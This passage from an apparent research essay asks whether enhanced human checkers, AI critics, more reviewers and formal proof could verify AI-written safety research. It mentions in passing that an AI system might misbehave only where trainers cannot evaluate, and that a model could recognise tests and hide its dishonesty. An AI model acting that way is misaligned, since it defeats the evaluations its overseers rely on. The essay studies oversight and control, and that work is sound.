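| AI, with people deciding when it is unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI has found | 91.3% |

People did worse than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low (71% against 61%).

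More able people would have added little to this arrangement. The figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people never saw. Even if people had made no mistakes on the 280 they rated, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. Better raters would add more only if they rated more of the sentences, including ones where the AI is confident.

The researchers also varied what the AI showed people about the difficult sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, with no significant net gain. DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that people might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer. Showing only search results and quotations worked better, raising accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right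 without lowering it where the AI was wrong.

In most experiments, combining people with AI has worked less well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. That average loss may no longer hold, since Recchia and colleagues note that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for the studies from 2022 and 2023.

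The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. With the same set-up, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with its help 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, enhancement could turn a checker who makes the AI's verdicts worse into one who improves them. But this evidence comes from comparing different tasks, not more and less able people doing the same task.

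### Whether someone has to check the critic

An AI critic that reports a flaw may be mistaken or dishonest. If people need a second AI to check the critic, they may need a third to check the second, and so on.

Leike replies that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, a programmer can check by running the program on that input, without having to trust the critic.

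Sometimes people also need help to confirm the flaw. Leike gives the example of a bug that only a complicated test can reveal, so people need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test. He sorts tasks into levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks directly, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level one, and level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level two. He thinks even level two would get people very far. But he concedes that it is hard to know a task's level, and therefore when to trust an assistant. The AI system may be better than its trainers at judging this, and may misbehave only on tasks they cannot evaluate.

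A more able checker would be able to confirm more flaws directly, so she would need fewer levels.

Leike's reply also covers only the flaws that a critic points out. Suppose 20 out of 100 reports are unsound, and a critic catches 95% of the unsound ones and never raises a false alarm. It will pass 81 reports, one of which is unsound. Now suppose the critic is instead a copy of the system that wrote the reports and has the same blind spots, so it passes all 100. When either critic passes a report, the checker reads "no flaws found", and she can't confirm this by looking at a flaw, because the critic hasn't pointed one out.

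Using AI critics from different companies should help, as it did in Litvak's experiment, but AI reviewers still resemble each other more than people do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI models and 3% of pairs from people. Part of the difference may arise because each AI model was limited to five criticisms and probably chose the most obvious ones.

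### A critic that finds 95% of flaws

A critic that finds nearly every flaw usually raises false alarms too. Suppose again that 20 of 100 reports are unsound, each with one fatal flaw. The critic makes ten objections to every report, each of which would be fatal if right. It finds 19 of the 20 flaws, so 981 of its 1,000 objections are wrong.

The laboratory rejects a report if its checker upholds at least one objection to it. An ordinary checker upholds 80% of correct objections and 5% of false ones, while an enhanced checker upholds 95% and 1%, respectively. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that neither checker looks for flaws herself.

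| Who judges the objections | Sound reports accepted (of 80) | Unsound reports accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the laboratory ignores them all | 80 | 20 |
| Nobody; the laboratory believes them all | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary checker | 48 | 3 |
| Enhanced checker | 72 | 2 |
| Somebody who is always right about objections | 80 | 1 |

Without a person, this excellent critic is useless, since the laboratory can only accept everything or reject everything. With an ordinary checker, it is already very useful. The enhanced checker's main advantage is that she correctly accepts 24 more sound reports. She lets through only slightly fewer unsound ones. Even perfect judgment of the critic's objections would let one through, because the critic missed its flaw and someone would have to find it by reading the report.

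At seven minutes each, 1,000 objections would take about 120 hours to judge, and fatal objections probably take longer than typical ones. The work is also discouraging, because only about one objection in 53 is correct. A checker who dismissed every objection without reading it would be right 98% of the time. After a few hundred false alarms, even a very able person may start dismissing them unread.

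### Whether help replaces ability or adds to it

AI help could make extra intelligence more useful, in which case the two are complements, or less useful, in which case they are substitutes. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with good AI critics has less reason to want enhanced checkers.

Jain and colleagues' results give some evidence that ability and AI help are substitutes. With practice, their raters' accuracy without help rose from 75% to 83%. The AI's evidence then no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues' AI judges gained only from critics that were better than they were. However, Jain and colleagues' raters improved through practice, which may not have the same effect as higher intelligence.

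A checker with a critic does two things, and help affects them differently. Let s be the chance that she finds a flaw herself, c the chance that the critic points it out, and h the chance that she upholds the critic's objection when it is correct. If these are independent, she catches the flaw with a probability of

s + (1 − s) × c × h

The critic makes s less important, because it will usually find what she overlooks, and h more important, because without a critic she has no objections to judge. Suppose c is 95%, and enhancement raises s from 40% to 60% and h from 80% to 95%.

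| Checker | Flaws caught alone | Flaws caught with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 86% |
| Enhanced | 60% | 96% |

A good critic can make enhancement more worthwhile for safety. Enhancement reduces the share of flaws missed from 60% to 40%, or by a third, for a checker who works alone, and from 14% to 4%, or by about 70%, for one with a critic. Missed flaws are the better measure for safety because the number of unsound reports a laboratory accepts depends on them. Ability and help look like substitutes when the gain is measured in percentage points, since enhancement adds 20 points to the share of flaws caught without the critic and only about 10 with it.

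The calculation also assumes that a checker searches as hard with a critic as she would alone, which she may not. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews drew their attention to more minor problems, but the developers found no more of the serious ones and saved no time. Suppose a critic points out 30% of the serious flaws, and an ordinary checker who relies on it finds 10% herself instead of 40%. Together they will catch about 32%, fewer than she would have caught alone. A laboratory can avoid this by having her read the report before she sees the criticisms.

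### Longer review, more reviewers and formal proof

If higher intelligence only makes a checker faster, a laboratory can get the same result by giving an ordinary checker more time. Some of Weber's mathematicians might have settled the doubtful step in a proof with more than 45 minutes. But more time doesn't help someone who would never think of the right question. Twenty minutes of research also made Recchia and colleagues' participants more confident even in wrong answers.

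More reviewers help most when they notice different things, as human reviewers evidently do, so a laboratory should collect their objections and not just count their votes. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. There is an 83% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 16% chance that at least three do and so win a majority vote. Somebody must still decide whether an objection is right, which is the same task as judging an AI critic's objections.

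Formal proof removes the need to check individual steps, but people must still check that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool for this that maps how the statements in a Lean project depend on each other. People may be worse at such checking than they think. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the program must meet, so it is a very small specification. If programmers misjudge these, a checker may well misjudge a page-long definition of honesty.

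| Method | Errors it catches best | Cost | When laboratories can use it | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Wrong numbers, contradictions, misused sources | Cents to about $50 a paper, plus the time to judge objections | Now | That "no flaws found" means something |
| Longer review | Errors the checker can follow but has no time to find | Days of an expert's time per paper | Now | The checker's own judgement |
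| More reviewers | Errors that only some reviewers would notice | One more review for each | Now | That the reviewers do not share a blind spot |
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps | Writing a formal version | Now for much of mathematics, but rarely for claims about a model's honesty | The definitions and the proof checker |
| Enhanced checkers | Probably errors that require comparing distant parts of an argument | Unknown | After a treatment for adults exists, or about 20 years after enhancement before birth | Their judgement where nobody else can follow |

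### Which decisions would go to the best checkers

AI systems can review research as fast as other AI systems write it. For its 2026 conference, the AI association AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 main submissions, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that this took less than 24 hours. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

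An exceptional checker who spends 25 hours on each paper and 1,500 hours a year on checking can check 60 papers a year. Ten such checkers would need more than 14 months to check the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day. A laboratory would have to save these checkers for decisions where their ability makes a difference and much else depends on the answer.

Definitions and benchmarks are a good use of exceptional checkers' time, because thousands of results may rely on one page. The final safety case is another. AI critics and ordinary reviewers can check the individual papers, while an exceptional checker asks whether the papers together establish the conclusion and whether they share an assumption. Mathematicians already divide their attention this way. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) contains a proof that a mathematician found with AI. He checked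 the theorem's statement, the overall structure, the main steps and how they depend on each other. He had AI agents audit the details, but treated their agreement as evidence for further checking and not as proof.

Disputed objections are another. In the example with 1,000 objections, two ordinary checkers could judge each one and pass the exceptional checker only those they disagree about. If they err independently at the rates given above, they will disagree about roughly 6 of the 19 correct objections and 93 of the 981 false ones. The exceptional checker could judge those 99 in about 12 hours, instead of the 120 needed for all 1,000.

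But if she sees only what others send her, she will never see the flaws that they all miss. The same problem arose with the 125 sentences that DeepMind's AI got wrong and no person looked at. She should therefore also read some accepted reports chosen at random. If 5% of the accepted reports are unsound, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one unsound report. Reading 60 would take her whole year, and she would still have to recognise the unsound one.

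## Why anyone should trust the verdict of an enhanced checker

Suppose an AI system writes an argument that a laboratory's next model will be honest, and an enhanced checker spends three weeks on it and reports that it is sound. Nobody else at the laboratory can fully follow her reasoning, so her colleagues must decide whether to trust her, much as they would otherwise have had to decide whether to trust the AI.

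An enhanced checker's colleagues need to trust her mainly when she accepts a case. If she rejects one because two of its claims rest on the same doubtful assumption, they can check the two claims themselves. Even if she can't explain a rejection, the laboratory loses at most some sound research and some time by believing her. But when she accepts a case, she has no flaw to show them, and they can't tell whether the case has no flaws or she missed one.

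An enhanced checker who accepts a piece of research could be lying or mistaken, and evidence against one possibility doesn't rule out the other. For the same reason, a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation might ask both whether the surgeon earns more by operating and how often his past diagnoses were right.

### Whether enhanced people would mean well

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people differ from AI systems most in their motives. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would have essentially our brain architecture and emotions. An AI system that sounds like a person may work quite differently inside, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect so large a difference between us and modestly smarter humans.

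They do see a risk that any group given the task of creating superintelligence could use it to seize power. They expect this problem to be tractable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with the right incentives. For a checker, the right incentives might mean the same pay whether she accepts or rejects a case, and no shares in the company that wants to release the model.

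An enhanced checker also has a selfish reason to be honest about whether a model would kill everyone, since she would die too. A scheming AI system, by contrast, might gain from a dishonest successor. But the checker's interests could still differ from other people's on less drastic questions, such as whose instructions a powerful model should follow.

The condition that intelligence rise slowly may be hard to meet. Doctors could perhaps treat an adult in stages and stop if her character changed. A child enhanced before birth gets the whole increase at once, so a gradual approach would mean enhancing each generation slightly more than the last and waiting some twenty years to see how each one turns out.

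### "Back off and augment"

The objection that relying on enhanced checkers repeats the problem with AI came up in 2023, in the comments on alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's post *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky wrote that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", not to back off and find a clever theory. Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem. He answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He said he had some guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

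One commenter called relying on enhanced humans a worse version of OpenAI's plan, because it also leaves alignment to future intelligences. The comparison is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* reports that both disagree with OpenAI's approach, which it describes as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI.

The commenter thought the human version was worse because people can control AI systems in ways that would be unacceptable with humans, and have stronger incentives to do so. A laboratory can put an AI system through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, inspect its internal workings, and delete it if it misbehaves, but it can't do any of this to an employee. So even if enhanced people are more likely to mean well, a laboratory may have more ways to find out whether an AI system means well.

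Another participant replied that the two plans pose different problems, because enhancement has to make people who are presumed to be aligned more intelligent, while the AI plan has to align a system that is presumed to be intelligent. The first commenter answered that assuming intelligence can rise without spoiling a person's values already makes it much easier to argue that AI can be aligned directly.

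In support, the thread quoted a writer known as jdp, who asked how far we can trust complex systems that we can't analyse piece by piece. He argued that if we can't trust a superintelligence for that reason, we can't trust enhanced brains either. He thought nobody who fears machines smarter than people would be comfortable around humans with IQs above 300 and ordinary drives for status.

An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 SDs above average, almost twice what Benson-Tilsen proposes, so jdp's example is weak evidence about smaller gains. Another reply in the thread drew a distinction that helps the case for enhancement. A language model may produce good outputs through mechanisms unrelated to caring about people, whereas humans do care about each other to some extent, and we can expect them to go on doing so unless someone radically rearranges their brains.

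This seems right as far as it goes, since people four or five SDs above the mean have not been noticeably more dangerous than others of their time. But people may also be fairly safe to each other because their abilities differ so little. Noosphere89 gives this explanation in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, and expects that a tenfold difference would lead to mass death or worse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that this is a major reason why humans don't wipe each other out, but thought that people often pass up chances to gain power even when nobody would catch them. If Shah is right, at least some of our safety comes from motives, which could survive enhancement.

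A checker is less dangerous than a ruler because she gives opinions and other people act on them. That protection weakens as those people get used to doing whatever she recommends.

Another commenter asked why augmented people would pay any attention to the writings, opinions or wishes of those who came before them. Nobody in the thread answered directly. Shared emotions make it likely that augmented people would care about other people, but not that they would agree with us about what is good for us.

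### What Benson-Tilsen worries about

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to collect every plausible way enhancement might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He warns that he does not believe many of the items as stated, though some give him real pause. Several concern judgement and values.

He suggests that society may find it harder to teach its values to people so unlike those it is used to, to support them, or to notice when they are mistaken, lying or overconfident. The checker's colleagues face this problem when they assess her verdict, and society may face it in the rest of her life.

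People who choose enhancement despite the reasons for caution may also be unusually reckless or sure of themselves. Parents who choose it for their children may want to enlist them in a cause. Persecution could make enhanced people antisocial. Those who are always the smartest in the room may overestimate their absolute ability, because they have had little practice at discovering that they are wrong.

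Benson-Tilsen also fears that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He says alignment research needs traits that depend less on IQ, including patience, humility and the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that strategic judgement must have surprisingly little to do with intelligence, because millions of people have an IQ above 145 but hardly any of them work on the risks from AI. This is weak evidence, since many of those people may have considered the risks and disagreed, or never thought about them.

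He also doesn't think it feasible or ethical to offer enhancement only to people of good character, so he assumes that it would be open to everyone. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the people be visibly altruistic from the start. A laboratory could still choose whom to hire from among those already enhanced, and look at how they have behaved over many years. But anyone who wants the job has a reason to appear altruistic. Kosoy raised a similar doubt about breeding humans for friendliness, since people might learn to game the measure, though she also thought this might be much easier than aligning AI.

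### Questions whose answers only the testers know

A checker's competence is easier to test than her motives, because a laboratory can compare her verdicts with the right answers wherever it knows them. The testers don't have to be as able as she is, because they can set problems whose answers they already know. For example, they can multiply two large primes and ask her to find the factors.

Alignment researchers could do something similar. A laboratory could train 40 small models and secretly make 20 of them dishonest in situations that ordinary tests rarely produce. AI systems would then write a case for the honesty of each model, and the checker would say which cases she believes. The testers would know the answers because they built the models, even if none of them could have worked them out from the written cases. If ordinary checkers get 24 right and she gets 36, she can evidently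 detect something they can't.

Such a test can't include the question the laboratory most wants answered, which is about a model more capable than any it has built. Anyone relying on the test has to assume that someone who judges small models well will also judge the larger one well. Developers make the same assumption about AI systems trained on problems they can grade. The assumption is probably safer for a person, because we know more about how human skills carry over, but nobody has experience with people at seven SDs.

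The test also can't reveal bad motives. A checker who wanted to deceive the laboratory could answer all 40 questions honestly and lie about the larger model.

### Planted errors, and errors that nobody planted

The laboratory can test the checker on real papers from her own field by planting errors in sound research, as medical journals did to test their reviewers. But people can only plant errors they can think of. If the checker is much more capable than the testers, she may find every planted error, and they still won't know whether she would find errors too subtle for them to invent. An AI system could plant subtler errors, provided the testers can confirm that each one is an error.

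The errors she reports that nobody planted are more interesting. If she points out 12 such mistakes in papers that ordinary reviewers had passed, and the reviewers agree about 11 once they see them, that is good evidence that she is more capable than they are and a good reason for them to look at the twelfth again.

Testing an enhanced checker measures only how well she finds flaws that others can recognise once someone points them out. If she reports a flaw that her colleagues can't understand, they don't know whether to count it as a success or a false alarm. A checker who passed every research report containing such a flaw would get the same score as one who caught them all.

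### Predictions that come true or don't

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would not be overconfident, and others could test whether this is true. Forecasters call someone well calibrated if they are neither overconfident nor underconfident. When a well-calibrated person says things are 90% likely, about 90% of them happen.

A laboratory could ask a checker for the probability that each of several hundred training methods will work, and then try them all. A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, is the average of

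(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the method works and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If half of the methods work, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, and is right nine times out of ten, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

Overconfidence shows up fairly quickly. If a checker says she is 99% sure of each of 100 predictions but is right only 95% of the time, there is about a 96% chance that at least two of them will fail. But a laboratory would need thousands of predictions to test her claim to be 99.9% sure, and the case for a dangerous model may well require that much confidence.

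These predictions must be settled while people can still act on the result, which rules out predicting that a model will never turn on its developers. The scores are also only as good as the measurements that settle the predictions, and deception can make those measurements wrong. Suppose the checker predicts that a new model will lie, but the laboratory's tests find it honest. If the model recognised the tests and hid its dishonesty, she is right but the laboratory will mark her wrong. A second checker who trusts the tests will get the better score, and the laboratory may promote him.

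### Agreement between checkers who worked apart

When nobody else can answer a question, a laboratory can still put it to several enhanced checkers who don't talk to each other. This gives some protection against dishonesty, because liars who can't coordinate may contradict each other, but less protection against mistakes.

Suppose each checker accepts 10% of unsound reports. The middle column of the table shows how often all of them accept the same unsound report if they err independently. The last column shows how often this happens if half of each checker's errors come from a blind spot they all share.

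| Number of checkers | All accept, independent errors | All accept, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |

If checkers share the blind spot, hiring more of them cannot bring the share of unsound reports they all miss below 5%. The laboratory would get no warning of this, because two checkers with the shared blind spot agree more often than two with independent errors. They give the same verdict on about 91% of unsound reports, compared with 82% for the independent pair.

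The same thing can happen when checkers list errors instead of giving verdicts. Suppose one finds 30 errors in a long safety case, another finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. Ecologists who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some of them use a formula that fits this situation:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 20 = 36

The two checkers have found 34 different errors between them, and the estimated total is 36, so about two should remain. But if the case also contains ten errors of a kind that neither checker can recognise, their lists don't change and the estimate is still 36.

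Enhanced checkers may be especially likely to share blind spots. There would be few of them at first, they might have the same teachers, and doctors might have chosen their genetic variants using the same polygenic scores. Benson-Tilsen thinks an early group could become a close community whose members fail in the same ways and correct each other less, while the rest of society trusts them too much. Yudkowsky and Soares cite shared brain architecture as a reason to trust enhanced people's motives, but it also makes shared biases more likely. Myside bias, for instance, seems about as strong in more intelligent people as in anyone else.

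A laboratory could reduce the danger by hiring checkers who grew up in different countries, learned the field from different people and disagree about how hard alignment is. It could also secretly test all of them with reports that rest on an assumption everyone in the field once believed but experiments have since refuted. The test would work only if the checkers hadn't heard of the refutation, and it would reveal only blind spots that somebody has already overcome.
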